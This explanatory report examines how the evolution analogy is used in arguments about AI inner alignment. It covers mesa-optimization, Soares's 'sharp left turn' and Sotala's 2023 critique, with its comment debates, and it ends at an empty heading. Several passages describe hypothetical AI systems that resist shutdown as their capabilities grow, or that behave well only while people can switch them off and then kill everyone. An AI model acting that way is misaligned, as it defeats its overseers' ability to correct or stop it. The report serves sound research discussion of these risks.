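# The evolution analogy in arguments about inner alignment, and the case for caution with it

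## The argument from human evolution to AI misalignment, up to 2022

Many researchers who fear that advanced AI will pursue goals nobody intended use human evolution as their main example. Natural selection shaped humans for millions of years according to how well their genes spread, yet people today mostly care about other things. The researchers expect something similar from AI systems that companies train to do useful work. The argument developed between the early 1990s and 2022, first in evolutionary psychology and then in writing on AI safety, and it uses terms from both fields.

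In natural selection, heritable variants become more common because they help their carriers survive and reproduce, as genes for thick fur do in a cold climate. Inclusive genetic fitness measures how well a gene variant gets copied into the next generation. It counts both the carriers' own offspring and the help they give to others who carry the variant. A woman's sister has about a 50% chance of sharing any rare variant the woman carries, so a variant that leads her to feed her sister's children can spread through those children.

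AI developers train a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings, by scoring what it does. An algorithm, usually some form of gradient descent, then adjusts the settings to improve the score. The score may be a loss, which measures error (such as how badly the network guessed the next word of a text), or a reward, which measures success. Either measure is called the outer objective. Developers don't write goals into the network by hand, so any goals it ends up with come from this training.

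Inner alignment is the match between the outer objective and the goals that the trained system pursues. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) illustrates a failure of inner alignment with a maze. The network earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. All the doors are red during training, so a network that heads for doors earns the same reward as one that heads for red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, only the network that heads for doors still does what its developers wanted. The change from red doors to blue is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations a system was trained in and those it later meets.

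### The argument in steps

Contraception is the standard example, and with it the argument runs as follows.

1. Natural selection shaped humans and their ancestors by a single measure, inclusive genetic fitness.
2. The humans who resulted do not have inclusive genetic fitness as their goal. They want sex, good food, friends and children, all of which went along with fitness in the ancestral environment, meaning the conditions in which selection shaped those wants.
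3. When conditions changed, the wants and the measure came apart. People who know perfectly well where babies come from use contraception, and keep the sex while preventing the offspring.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the respect that matters here: an outer process keeps whatever scores well, without putting the scoring rule into the system as its goal.
5. Therefore an AI that developers train on some outer objective need not pursue that objective itself, and the difference may show only after training, when circumstances change.

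(Kaj Sotala rejected the opening premise in 2023, on the ground that selection favours particular traits and that fitness only measures how strongly it does so.)

Writers use the human case to support claims of different strength. Some want only to prove that inner goals can differ from an outer objective, and one real instance of the right kind is enough for that. Others treat human history as evidence that a mismatch in AI is likely, or that it will be large. A single case is much weaker evidence for this, and the argument also needs a reason to think that training shares whatever caused the mismatch in humans. The most ambitious use of the analogy concerns timing. Human abilities grew far beyond anything selection had tested them on, while human attachment to fitness did not keep up. From this, some writers infer that an AI's capabilities will at some point jump ahead of its alignment.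 That inference requires the human case to be a good guide to the order and speed of events as well as to their outcome.

### From salted eggs to inner optimizers

The claim about humans is older than the claim about AI. In 1992 the anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, objected to colleagues who explained each piece of behaviour as an attempt to raise fitness. If a woman named Susan salted her eggs, these colleagues would ask how the salt helps her reproduce. Tooby and Cosmides would ask what mechanism makes people like salt, and how it fitted the body's need for salt and the chances of finding any in the Pleistocene. Selection built that mechanism over many generations, and the mechanism now leads Susan to salt her eggs. They thought that any goals people do have are immediate ones, like staying warm or protecting an infant,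 and that a goal such as maximizing one's fitness was probably impossible to build into any computational system.

If no mind could hold fitness as a goal, the fact that humans don't hold it is poor evidence about goals that a mind could hold.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and wrote much of the early work on AI risk, took up John Tooby and Leda Cosmides's view that "individual organisms are best thought of as adaptation-executers". His essay *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers* (2007) applies this view to taste buds. Fifty thousand years ago, a liking for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. People still have that liking, but a scoop of ice cream now contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything in the ancestral environment. A person deliberately trying to maximize their inclusive genetic fitness would never eat a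 cookie unless starving.

Yudkowsky also compares the taste bud to a screwdriver, whose purpose exists only in its designer's mind. The screwdriver will not reshape itself when someone tries it on the wrong screw. Similarly, the history that produced the taste bud is separate from its effects today, when it may lead people to eat chocolate, gain weight and have fewer children. The essay added to the later argument the idea that a thing need not contain the criterion that shaped it, and that a change of surroundings can expose the difference between that criterion and what the thing does.

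Yudkowsky brought contraception into the argument in a companion essay from the same month, *Thou Art Godshatter*, which asks why evolution produced brains that would later invent condoms. Yudkowsky thinks, unlike Tooby and Cosmides, that a creature that cared only about reproduction is possible in principle. It would eat because it knew that starving creatures leave no descendants. But the brains that came before ours could not reason like that. An animal that eats sugary apples in autumn stores fat, survives the winter, mates in spring and has young in summer. It can't work this out, but it doesn't need to if it finds apples delicious. So selection for fitness alone produced many short-range rewards, for eating, nesting, helping siblings and having sex, which Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". When the ancestors of humans later became able to plan, they planned for the rewards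 already in place, because that took a far smaller change than rebuilding the brain around fitness.

Neither essay draws a conclusion about AI, and the second essay's explanation does not apply to AI without further argument. Yudkowsky attributes the splintering mainly to the stupidity of evolution, which cannot reorganize a whole design at once. He remarks that a human engineer would have stated the goal outright, so that people would not use condoms. Developers of neural networks are human engineers, but they don't state goals outright either. They leave the network's settings to gradient descent, which, like evolution, works by small local changes. Much of the later debate was about whether AI training is closer to human engineering or to evolution.

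The link to AI came in the following decade under the name "optimization daemons". According to LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons*, an Arbital article, probably from 2016, used that name for optimizers that arise when another process applies heavy optimization pressure. Humans are the daemons of natural selection, and the worry was that a powerful AI might produce its own daemons that break its alignment.

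Hubinger and colleagues thought the name too anthropomorphic and replaced it with "mesa-optimizer", which this report calls an inner optimizer. They defined an optimizer as a system that internally searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score high on an objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimizer, because its designer did the searching. Most organisms are more like the bottle cap. Plants, for example, follow rules that selection has already worked out for them. Humans also plan, so they can do things with no precedent in their evolutionary past, such as building computers or deciding to have no children. *Willpower, Human and Machine*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a more everyday example, in which evolution made the writer feel hunger and he satisfied it by planning to get a slice of Swiss cheese from the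 fridge.

The 2019 paper is careful about how much it rests on this. In a footnote Hubinger and colleagues call the human case "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)" and add that they do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny. That is the modest use, a proof that mismatch can happen. Their reasons for expecting a mismatch in AI come from how training works, which they write as

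$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\big[O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big]$$

Here θ is the network's settings, π is its behaviour, *O*<sub>base</sub> is the outer objective and *O*<sub>mesa</sub> is the goal the network pursues. Training picks the settings whose behaviour scores best on the outer objective. The network's own goal affects the score only through its behaviour, so any two goals that lead to the same behaviour in training get the same score, as with the doors and the red things. This argument does not depend on human evolution.

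The paper uses evolution again to illustrate why a substitute goal can even be the better one to have. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that a stubbed toe slightly lowers its chances of reproducing twenty years later. Feeling pain makes that calculation unnecessary. The paper then describes a difference that weakens the comparison. Evolution specifies a brain indirectly, through DNA, and early humans could not have learned about DNA or fitness from anything they saw or heard. To want fitness, they would have needed a model of it from birth, which would have added a great deal of complexity. Gradient descent sets a network's connections directly, without this bottleneck, and a network whose input does contain information about its objective would not need the model built in.

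### The 2022 statements

By 2022 Yudkowsky was using the analogy to support a stronger claim, that a mismatch between an AI's goals and its training objective is likely, indeed the default. Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) is a numbered list of reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, AI at or above human level across the board, will kill everyone. Point 16 argues that training hard on an exact loss function does not create an AI that keeps pursuing that function when its circumstances change. It cites humans as evidence, saying that this is what happened "in the only case we know about". Yudkowsky adds that there are deep theoretical reasons to expect the same again, since a search with limited resources will first find solutions that score well without being inner-aligned.

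In point 15, Yudkowsky argues that the mismatch between human wants and reproductive fitness appeared late. Farming began some 40,000 years into a 50,000-year rise of modern humans and, in his account, did not cause the mismatch. It came later, when a burst of technology that included contraception arrived much faster than selection could respond. People also began to reflect on themselves more and to take more of their behaviour from culture, so many of the conditions that had kept human wants aligned with fitness failed at once. He expects a sharp gain in AI capability to similarly break whatever had kept the AI well-behaved until then.

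He anticipated the reply about DNA. Some readers, he writes, will say that gradient descent has less of an information bottleneck. He answers that they give great weight to examples in which no outer process produced a general intelligence, and little to the one example in which one did. This is a disagreement about which evidence is relevant, and his answer does not show that the bottleneck was irrelevant to the human outcome. If the bottleneck was a main cause, the human case is weaker evidence about systems without one.

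In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's colleague at MIRI, separated the claims more fully. He had heard the objection that humans love their children and so are close to what evolution selected for. He first defends the premise that fitness is not what people want. He asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that did the same job for your genes better, and whether you would agree to be killed if something made of your atoms would then spread your genes as widely as those atoms could. He also argues that parents would go on loving children who somehow gave up having genomes.

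These questions support the premise well. Soares treats it as a separate and more controversial claim that a future would go badly if an AI valued goodness only in the way humans value fitness. For that he relies on a general point about optimization: two goals that agree in ordinary conditions tend to recommend very different things at the extremes, and a powerful AI would push to the extremes. The human case illustrates this without proving it, since people have not yet had that kind of power. (He also grants that evolution is not the sort of thing that can want anything, and thinks this makes matters no better.)

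The best-known statement of the claim that capabilities will outrun alignment is Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). It named the "sharp left turn", a moment when an AI's abilities begin to work far outside anything it was trained on and its alignment does not generalize with them. The later review *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* notes that the post elaborates on a point in *AGI Ruin*, where Yudkowsky had written that hominids generalized their abilities as far as the Moon while their inner goals drifted from fitness.

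Soares calls the evolution of humans his "central analogy". Apes ate because they were hungry, since they could not reason about spreading their genes. Humans can, but they still eat for pleasure and have invented condoms. Yet humans reached the Moon without being bred for rocket engineering over generations. For AI, he imagines a company called OpenMind that trains a system across many games and simulations to follow instructions, let certain characters remove it from play, and answer moral questions well. Everything goes smoothly until the system's abilities suddenly increase. Its ability to judge situations accurately carries over to new situations, but its willingness to accept shutdown does not.

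The analogy does not explain why this should happen, so Soares proposes a mechanism. He argues that very different tasks all require the same skills of accurate thinking, so many kinds of training push a system towards general competence. Nothing comparable pushes it towards the goals its developers prefer, because a competent system can pursue almost any goal. (Yudkowsky's version is that contact with reality corrects wrong beliefs but not goals that merely happened to fit the training cases.) Staying in operation also helps with nearly any goal, so a more capable system has more reason to work around training that taught it to accept being switched off. Soares says he is summarizing his position and leaving aside the counterarguments, including the suggestion that humans owe their power to culture, which Quintin Pope developed into a full objection in 2023.

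Soares also conceded that much of the advance evidence he would expect was already available, so people who doubted him then would probably keep doubting until it was too late. Good results on moral questions before the turn would not reassure him. In the follow-up post, he went through research proposals of the time to explain why he considered the problem neglected.

The first commenter on the original post identified the weak point in this argument. They wrote that AI development will resemble human evolution in some ways and differ in others, and that any method that succeeds in aligning an AI will use at least one of the differences. The human example therefore cannot show whether a method is promising or hopeless until someone has worked out which differences matter.

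## Sotala's 2023 case that evolution selects for traits, not for fitness

Kaj Sotala, who writes about psychology and AI risk, published *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* on LessWrong on 4 November 2023. He rejects two premises of the argument from evolution. The first is that natural selection optimized humans for inclusive genetic fitness. He calls this a verbal shorthand that is technically incorrect. The second is that humans have since stopped pursuing what selection shaped them to pursue. He considers this misleading at best.

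Sotala relies throughout on the distinction in the post's title, between selection target and selection strength. A selection target is the trait or goal that a selection process favours, such as dark wings in moths. Selection strength is how large an advantage the process gives to that trait. In Sotala's view, fitness measures selection strength and is never the target. The idea had a precedent in the philosophy of biology. In *The concepts of fitness and selection in evolutionary biology*, Kimbrough (1980) compared four definitions of fitness, including inclusive fitness, and concluded that fitness measures the intensity of selection under each. He thought this explained why biologists can state the basic theory of evolution without mentioning fitness.

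### The moth arithmetic

Sotala first shows how fitness is calculated. If 1% of a moth's offspring survive to breed, and each survivor has 300 offspring on average, the moths have a fitness of 0.01 × 300 = 3. If a gene for dark wings raises survival to 1.33%, its carriers have a fitness of 4. When the two types start in equal numbers, the dark moths make up almost 90% of the population after seven generations. The fitness values determine how fast the dark wings spread, but they would be the same if the advantage had come from better hearing.

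He then imagines breeding moths himself because he likes light ones. In this simplified example, a single gene controls colour. It has two versions, or alleles, one light and one dark, and every moth carries two copies of the gene. He lets all the light moths breed, along with the intermediate and dark ones that look light enough to him. Each breeding moth passes on 100 copies of the gene.

| Moths | Number | Share that breeds | Breeders | Light copies passed on | Dark copies passed on |
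|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light (two light alleles) | 36 | 100% | 36 | 3,600 | 0 |
| Intermediate (one of each) | 48 | 75% | 36 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Dark (two dark alleles) | 16 | 50% | 8 | 0 | 800 |
| All | 100 | 80% | 80 | 5,400 | 2,600 |

The light allele's share of the copies rose from 0.60 (120 of 200) to 0.675 (5,400 of 8,000). Its fitness, the number of copies passed on per starting copy, is 5,400/120 = 45. The dark allele's fitness is 2,600/80 = 32.5.

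Sotala thinks it would be weird to say that the breeder was optimizing the moths for fitness. The breeder wanted light moths, and the gap between 45 and 32.5 shows how strongly he favoured them. If he had wanted dark moths, the dark allele would have had the higher fitness. Sotala calls this tautological, since whatever a process selects has the highest fitness by definition. That isn't quite right under the usual definition of fitness in biology, which is the *expected* number of offspring. As Kimbrough points out, if an accident kills one of two identical twins before it can breed, the twins still had the same fitness. Which variants are fitter, and whether selection has happened at all, are still questions of fact.

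The role of fitness becomes clearer in the Price equation, which the geneticist George Price devised to track the average of any trait from one generation to the next. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives it in a form that one can write as

$$\Delta\bar z = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w,z)}{\bar w} + \text{change in transmission}$$

Here *z* is the trait, *w* is fitness and a bar marks an average. The last term covers mutation and other differences between parents and their offspring, and it is zero in this example. Let *z* be the share of light alleles a moth carries (1, 0.5 or 0) and *w* its chance of breeding (1, 0.75 or 0.5). The average of *z* is 0.60, the average of *w* is 0.80, and the average of their product is 0.54. The covariance is therefore 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.80 = 0.06, and the change in lightness is 0.06/0.80 = 0.075. The frequency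 of the light allele rises from 0.60 to 0.675, as before. Fitness is used only to weight each moth, and lightness is what changes.

The trait can also be fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, so the result is a version of Ronald Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, in which, without mutation, average fitness rises by the variance in fitness divided by average fitness. In a sexual species, only the additive variance counts, which is the part that comes from the summed separate effects of alleles. Here all the variance is additive, because each light allele adds 25 percentage points to a moth's chance of breeding. The variance is 0.03, so the average chance of breeding rises by 0.03/0.80 = 0.0375, from 0.80 to 0.8375.

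Sotala agrees that this process raises average fitness. But a moth's chance of breeding is 0.5 plus half its share of light alleles, so the 0.0375 rise in average fitness is just half the rise in the average share of light alleles. If the breeder instead let all the dark moths breed and only half the light ones, starting from the same 100 moths, the light allele would fall from 0.60 to about 0.51. The average chance of breeding would still rise, from 0.70 to about 0.74. Someone who knew only that average fitness had risen could not tell whether the moths had become lighter or darker.

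### Selection of and selection for

Sotala chose a human breeder because a breeder's target is obvious. He says the equations stay the same if birds do the selecting. That is correct, but the equations can't identify a target in either case. *The Mathematics of Evolution* (2022) notes that the covariance between the trait and fitness doesn't establish causation. The trait could cause the fitness, the fitness could cause the trait, or a third factor could cause both.

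The philosopher Elliott Sober supplied the missing causal idea decades earlier. Sober (2008), in *Fodor's Bubbe Meise Against Darwinism*, returns to his old example of a toy that filters marbles through round holes. All the round marbles happen to be red, and all the square ones are some other colour. Only red marbles get through, so there is selection *of* red marbles, but the selection is *for* roundness, because being round is what lets them through. In a population, selection of a trait means only that its carriers have higher average fitness, while selection for a trait means that having it causes organisms to survive and reproduce better.

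Experiments can separate the effects of two traits that occur together. *Natural Selection, Causality, and Laws* (Sober, 2010) gives the example of the heart, which pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise. A biologist could muffle the noise without stopping the pumping, or stop the pumping and keep the noise, and see which change hurt the animal's chances of survival.

In these terms, Sotala's moths are an ordinary case of selection for a trait. Sober lists dark colour in moths among the traits for which biologists often think they have excellent evidence of selection. Whether there could also be selection for *fitness* depends on how fitness is defined. If it is a count of copies, there can't be, because a count can't cause itself. But some philosophers define fitness as an overall ability to survive and reproduce, which could well cause an animal to leave more offspring. They define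 natural selection by differences in this ability, whereas others define it by particular traits that affect reproduction.

Jeler, in *Trait-centered vs. fitness-centered definitions of natural selection*, argues for defining selection by traits, using an imaginary population of Sober's. Half the animals resist predators well but catch diseases easily, and the other half resist disease well but are vulnerable to predators. If the two dangers are equally deadly, all the animals have the same overall fitness, yet predators and disease both kill selectively. Jeler also cites a similar case from a laboratory study of water boatmen, a kind of insect, in which fights between males favoured large bodies and worked against large front-leg segments. Since large males also tended to have large leg segments, the two effects cancelled out, and there was no net selection on leg size.

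So Sotala's description has respectable support, though specialists also defend others. He checked two textbooks, by his own account skimming them rather lightly, and found no talk of evolution optimizing for fitness in either. Some biologists still look for a quantity that selection improves. Fromhage, Jennions and colleagues write in *Fitness as the organismal performance measure guiding adaptive evolution* that clarifying in what sense, if any, selection improves the design of organisms is a long-standing problem, and they name inclusive fitness as one proposed solution.

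### Why the target keeps changing

Sotala argues that the traits selection favours can change, which makes the distinction between target and strength more important. In England, light peppered moths were common while light wings hid them from birds. When factories blackened some cities, dark moths spread there, until pollution fell and light moths took over again. Average fitness may have been rising in both periods, but through opposite changes in wing colour. Sotala describes evolution as selecting for traits that are "in an important sense chosen at random", meaning that the circumstances which favour a trait can shift at any time.

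A population's own evolution can change which traits selection favours. Sotala gives the example of bacteria that produce a poison together with an antidote. Making both takes energy, but while these bacteria are rare, the poison gives them a net advantage by killing competitors. Once every survivor is immune, the poison is useless, and bacteria that make only the antidote do better. When no bacteria make the poison any more, the antidote wastes energy too, and bacteria that make neither take over. The population is then vulnerable to the poison, so making it becomes an advantage again and the cycle restarts.

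Biologists call this frequency-dependent selection, because the advantage of a trait depends on how common it is. In Sober's example, taken from Fisher's theory of sex ratios, a surplus of males creates selection for producing daughters if mating is random and sons and daughters take the same resources to raise.

Frequency dependence can also make average fitness fall. Sotala takes an example from one of his textbooks, in which some bushes evolve trunks. The trees shade their neighbours and take their water and nutrients, but a trunk takes a lot of resources to grow, and trees that shade each other produce little fruit. To use invented numbers, if *x* is the share of trees, a bush might have a fitness of 3 − 2*x* and a tree 3.5 − 2*x*. A tree is always 0.5 fitter than a bush, so the trees take over. The average fitness is 3 − 1.5*x*, which falls from 3 with only bushes to 1.5 with only trees.

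This seems to contradict Fisher's theorem that average fitness rises. When half the plants are trees, trees have a fitness of 2.5, bushes have a fitness of 2, and the average is 2.25. One generation later, the share of trees is about 0.556. If the fitness of each type had stayed the same, the average would have risen by 0.028, which is the variance in fitness (0.0625) divided by the average (2.25). But the additional trees cast more shade, which lowers every plant's fitness by 0.111, so the average falls to about 2.17. According to *Universal expressions of population change by the Price equation* (2015), Price worked out that Fisher had meant only the first of these changes, the one measured with the population's initial state held fixed.

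Selection can also fail to raise average fitness for other reasons. Harris shows that when the mutation rate is high enough, a very fit type can lose to a less fit one if most small changes ruin the fitter type while the other tolerates them. Kimbrough mentions the "grandchildless" gene in fruit flies, which gives its carriers more offspring, but all of them are sterile.

These cases are good evidence against the idea that selection moves a species towards some maximum of average fitness. They are consistent with the more modest claim that selection favours whichever variant is fitter than its rivals at the time. The trees were fitter than their rivals at every stage, even while they made things worse for everyone.

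### What people still want

The second half of the post moves from wings to human desires. Sotala accepts that we should expect people to have the desires that selection favoured, and he thinks they do. He lists three that bear on children: to have sex, to have children, and to care for and protect children, including other people's. People also want many other things, and how much weight each desire gets depends on culture and circumstances. On this view, someone who chooses a career over a family is still following the desires that selection favoured, but with different weights.

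In answer to Yudkowsky's claim that contraception helped to break the link between human wants and fitness, Sotala points out that hunter-gatherers could already limit their families by infanticide. A newborn dies if nobody looks after it, so the desire for sex could never have been enough by itself to produce surviving children.

His evidence comes mainly from *The Anthropology of Childhood*. The Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of Brazil allowed three children per family. Among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of the 141 births in one study (38%) ended in infanticide. Farmers, whose children can soon be put to work, also had more children than foragers, whose children need carrying and feeding and produce little until well into their teens. Sotala cites the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning modern people to forager habits. If so,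 small modern families come from the same evolved weighing of desires that shaped family size in the past.

The evidence for a separate drive to look after children is convincing, because human infants would not survive without one. It is less clear that this evidence shows a drive to *have* children, before there is any child to love. Sober's test would require showing that wanting children in advance caused people to raise more of them than liking sex and loving babies would alone.

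Ayoreo women commonly had several brief affairs before settling into something like marriage, and they often buried the babies from those affairs at birth. Some of the 54 deaths may therefore have delayed when a woman raised a family without reducing how many children she raised.

Measured fertility is a bigger problem for the comparison with foragers. The demographer Nancy Howell found that !Kung women in southern Africa who had finished having children had borne 4.7 on average, which is low for foragers. Anthropologists estimated about eight births per woman for the Ache when they lived in the forest. Even if half of those children died before adulthood, more than two per !Kung woman and about four per Ache woman would have survived. A modern population with low child mortality needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace itself, and many rich countries are well below that. South Korea had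 0.72 births per woman in 2023. Foragers did have fewer children than farmers, but the lowest modern birth rates are far below forager levels.

Sotala also relies on a 2022 survey in which 22% of people neither had nor wanted children, and concludes that the other 78% either had or wanted them. But the 78% would also include childless people who were undecided or didn't mind either way. Some parents also never planned to have children. The figure is an upper limit on the share of people who have or want children, and it doesn't show how many children they want.

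In the comments, gwern objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception because it comes after a pregnancy, which takes a great deal of the mother's energy and may kill her. He argued that this is why contraception changes birth rates so much wherever it arrives. Sotala replied that he had not meant the two were equivalent. Another commenter thought gwern was exaggerating the danger, and cited a German midwife who recorded one maternal death in 350 births. Over eight births that would still be a risk of about 2%, and each pregnancy would still take a great deal of energy. People have long had some control over family size through infanticide, but contraception let them exercise it with far less energy and risk to the mother.

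In the same discussion Sotala granted that one could see falling birth rates as a large shift. He gave them less weight than the fact that most people still want children, partly because the fall is recent and might not last. He was choosing to measure what people want, which has changed little since humans were foragers, rather than how many children they have, which has changed a lot.

### A constant target

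Sotala then applies this argument to AI. A developer who trains a network to classify pictures rewards correct classification throughout, whereas evolution may reward light wings in one century and dark wings in the next. If the analogy holds at all, he argues, a trained AI should be more likely than an evolved animal to keep doing what it was selected to do. Training an AI to care about human values would resemble selecting humans to care about their offspring, and that concern survived the growth of human abilities. Humans also have many competing desires that can outweigh it. An AI trained only to care about human values might not have such desires, so its alignment could generalize better than ours did. Soares inferred the opposite from the same history when he predicted a sharp left turn.

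The conclusion assumes that developers can select for caring the way a breeder selects for lightness. But developers score behaviour, and a reward that never changes can still fit more than one goal, as in the maze with the red doors. A constant target removes one source of mismatch that evolution had, but it doesn't remove this ambiguity.

Sotala offers the inference only as weak evidence. He says that he would be "cautious around reasoning by analogy" and doubts that the human case supports any strong claim about AI. He also thinks there are more direct arguments for worrying about AI, which don't rely on evolution.

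## Replies to Sotala, and what remained of the argument

The commenter leogao accepted most of Sotala's biology but still thought natural selection a reasonable analogy for inner misalignment. Their exchange, in the comments under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, began with Sotala's moth example, which treated selection by a breeder and by birds alike because the same equations describe both. leogao thought the causes run in different directions. A breeder could choose "light" or "dark" at random and let moths breed accordingly, so the choice of colour determines fitness. In the wild, dark wings spread in a sooty city because they help moths survive and reproduce there, and knowing this lets someone predict which colour will win when the soot clears. For that reason, leogao considered survival and reproduction closer to the target than any colour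 is.

Another commenter used fur to show how both descriptions can be true. Selection favours long fur in cold places and short fur in warm ones, but it has also favoured the rule "long if cold, otherwise short", and some animals do follow such a rule. In principle, one could write out fitness as a single enormous rule covering every environment, but no animal could carry it, because species lose adaptations they have stopped using and a dragonfly's brain is too small to hold the idea of fitness. This commenter concluded that nobody in evolution's place could have selected for fitness *instead of* particular traits, because selecting for fitness means favouring whatever traits work at the time. The limits on complexity explain why selection produced a set of particular desires.

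leogao was happy to give up the phrase "fitness is the objective" and thought the argument about AI could do without it. Shifting demands also occur in reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a system acts and receives rewards. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, might at first learn a tactic that beats weak opponents. Once every version in the training pool has learned the defence, the tactic stops earning rewards.

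leogao also denied that the argument needs humans to have acquired new drives. It needs only old drives with new consequences. In leogao's example, an AI wants to make tiny metallic squiggles, a stock example of a worthless goal. While people can switch it off, it makes them happy, because that keeps it running. When they no longer can, it kills everyone and makes squiggles. It wanted the same thing throughout.

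### The weak and strong versions

Sotala replied that his post had muddled two versions of the argument. The weak version is that a goal formed in training may produce behaviour that differs from what was intended, by an unknown amount, once circumstances change. He accepted this version and said his post had little bearing on it. He rejected the strong version, which holds that human history shows AI behaviour will by default depart drastically from what developers trained. He thought many statements of the argument implied the strong version, whether or not their writers intended it.

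Sotala argued that the strong version of the argument works only if evolution consistently optimized for one thing. Otherwise, the lack of a single target explains modern human behaviour as well as a departure from that target does. He thought AlphaGo was a poor parallel because its developers always reward winning, even as the winning tactics change. To match the case of the bacteria that gain and lose their poison, they would have to reward AlphaGo for winning until it won reliably, and then reward it for losing.

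leogao answered that a winning board looks different against different opponents, just as surviving looks different among different dangers. Sotala replied that the winner always holds more territory. But the same is true of reproduction, as leogao had pointed out, since it always looks like having many children. Described as tactics, both targets move, and described as results, both stay put. The bacteria don't break the parallel.

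Sotala had a better argument in the same reply. Humans never had fitness as their only explicit goal because their ancestors weren't intelligent enough for that to work. The strong version takes this as a reason to expect misaligned AI, although developers could train an AI towards one explicit goal from the beginning. He called this a kind of bait and switch. (leogao doubted that even AlphaGo reasons from an abstract desire to win, and expected a pile of separate drives for different situations. Sotala expected the same, but thought the rewards would still push all those drives in one direction.)

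leogao's second reply was that the weak version is "the only and sufficient argument" for inner misalignment and a very sharp left turn. Some human drives, such as the one for breathing, are hardly distinct from the behaviour. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, say almost nothing about what to do, so people have to reason about how to satisfy them. When the facts change, that reasoning can suddenly recommend actions that selection never had a chance to favour.

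The example was the eradication of disease. For nearly all of history, nobody could do anything useful towards eradicating a disease, and people often took illness for a punishment from the gods. An observer would have seen no drive to eradicate disease. Then, almost instantly on an evolutionary timescale, drives that people already had led them to learn to mass-produce microscopic biological products, set up international bodies and eradicate smallpox. leogao added that this argument doesn't depend on whether training has one goal or many, or on whether the goal changes.

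Sotala found this quite different from what Yudkowsky and Soares had written, since their versions start from the premise that humans were optimized for fitness. He also doubted that new behaviour alone makes a sharp left turn. If people in the distant past were told about sorcerers who destroyed a disease forever, they might wonder why the sorcerers bothered to cure other tribes, but they would understand the motive and perhaps cheer. He thought that if an AI's drives carried over to new situations in that way, we would generally still be happy with the result.

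That comfort depends on the AI having had good drives to begin with. Sotala was comparing modern people with their own ancestors, and the squiggle-making AI would pass the same test, since its later self would find nothing strange in what its earlier self wanted. His examples are some evidence that drives survive a large growth in ability, but they aren't evidence about whether training instils the intended ones. leogao's examples show how much can follow from an old drive in new conditions, but not how often training produces a bad one.

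### Reward as a measure of update strength

Quintin Pope, who had commented on a draft of Sotala's post, carried its title over to AI. Reward, he wrote, "is a measure of update strength, not the selection target". He pointed to REINFORCE, a basic algorithm for reinforcement learning. Leaving out the discount that it can apply to later rewards, its update is

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \alpha\, G_t\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \theta_t)$$

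Here θ is again the network's settings, *s*<sub>t</sub> is the situation at step *t*, *a*<sub>t</sub> is the action the network took, and π is the probability it gave to that action. The gradient ∇ is the direction of change in the settings that makes the action more likely. The learning rate α is a fixed step size, and the return *G*<sub>t</sub> is the total reward from that step onwards. The update therefore follows a direction determined by the action, with the step size multiplied by the return.

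A simulated mouse at a fork has a single setting θ that makes it turn right with probability *p* = 1/(1 + e<sup>−θ</sup>). At θ = 0 the chance is 50%. If the mouse turns right, the gradient is 1 − *p* = 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.5, a return of 1 raises θ to 0.25 and the chance of turning right to 56%. A return of 2 raises the chance to 62%, and a return of 0 changes nothing. Reward, like fitness for Sotala's moths, determines how much weight each case has in changing the behaviour.

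The same algebra also supports the ordinary description, that training maximizes reward. Suppose right turns earn 1 and left turns earn nothing. The average update is then α*p*(1 − *p*), and *p*(1 − *p*) is the slope of the expected reward as θ changes, so on average the algorithm moves θ towards higher expected reward. Both this description and Pope's are true of the update, but neither is enough to determine what goals a network trained this way will have.

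Pope proposed judging how predictable a training process is by looking at which behaviours it actually reinforced, instead of comparing a "true outer objective" with a "true inner objective". He thought the actions taken in training carry most of the information the network learns from. As evidence he quoted *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, which found that offline training can produce good, safe behaviour even when every reward is zero or has the wrong sign. In offline training, however, the system learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, so a good record can make up for bad rewards. According to the passage Pope quoted, online methods, in which the system learns from its own attempts, are known to be sensitive to the design of the reward.

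Pope's main example was an experiment from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. The researchers trained a simulated mouse to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze. When they moved the cheese, the mouse still went to the upper right. Many people read this as a failure of inner alignment, because the mouse was rewarded for getting cheese but went to a corner instead. Pope read the behavior as highly consistent, because the mouse had gone to that corner throughout training and kept going there.

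Both readings fit, but Pope's is easier to give once the result is known. Every successful run in training took the mouse to both the corner and the cheese, so the record of reinforced behaviour doesn't show which of the two it would go to when they were in different places. Someone had to move the cheese to find out. The same was true of the network with the red doors, where the training record didn't settle the question either. Pope doesn't think the record settles everything. In a later comment, Pope called the hypothesis that such agents "just do what they're trained to do, without any weirdness" much closer to true than most people on LessWrong believe, but still false.

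One commenter had a similar worry about Sotala's approach and couldn't tell what would count as a false prediction. The claim that selection favoured two eyes and people have two eyes, for example, seems true whatever happens. Another answered that an anthropologist 100,000 years ago would have noticed empathy, parenting instincts and revenge, might have predicted that they would last, and would have been right. That is a real prediction, but only about which drives last, not about what people will do with them.

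### Does a loss dissolve too?

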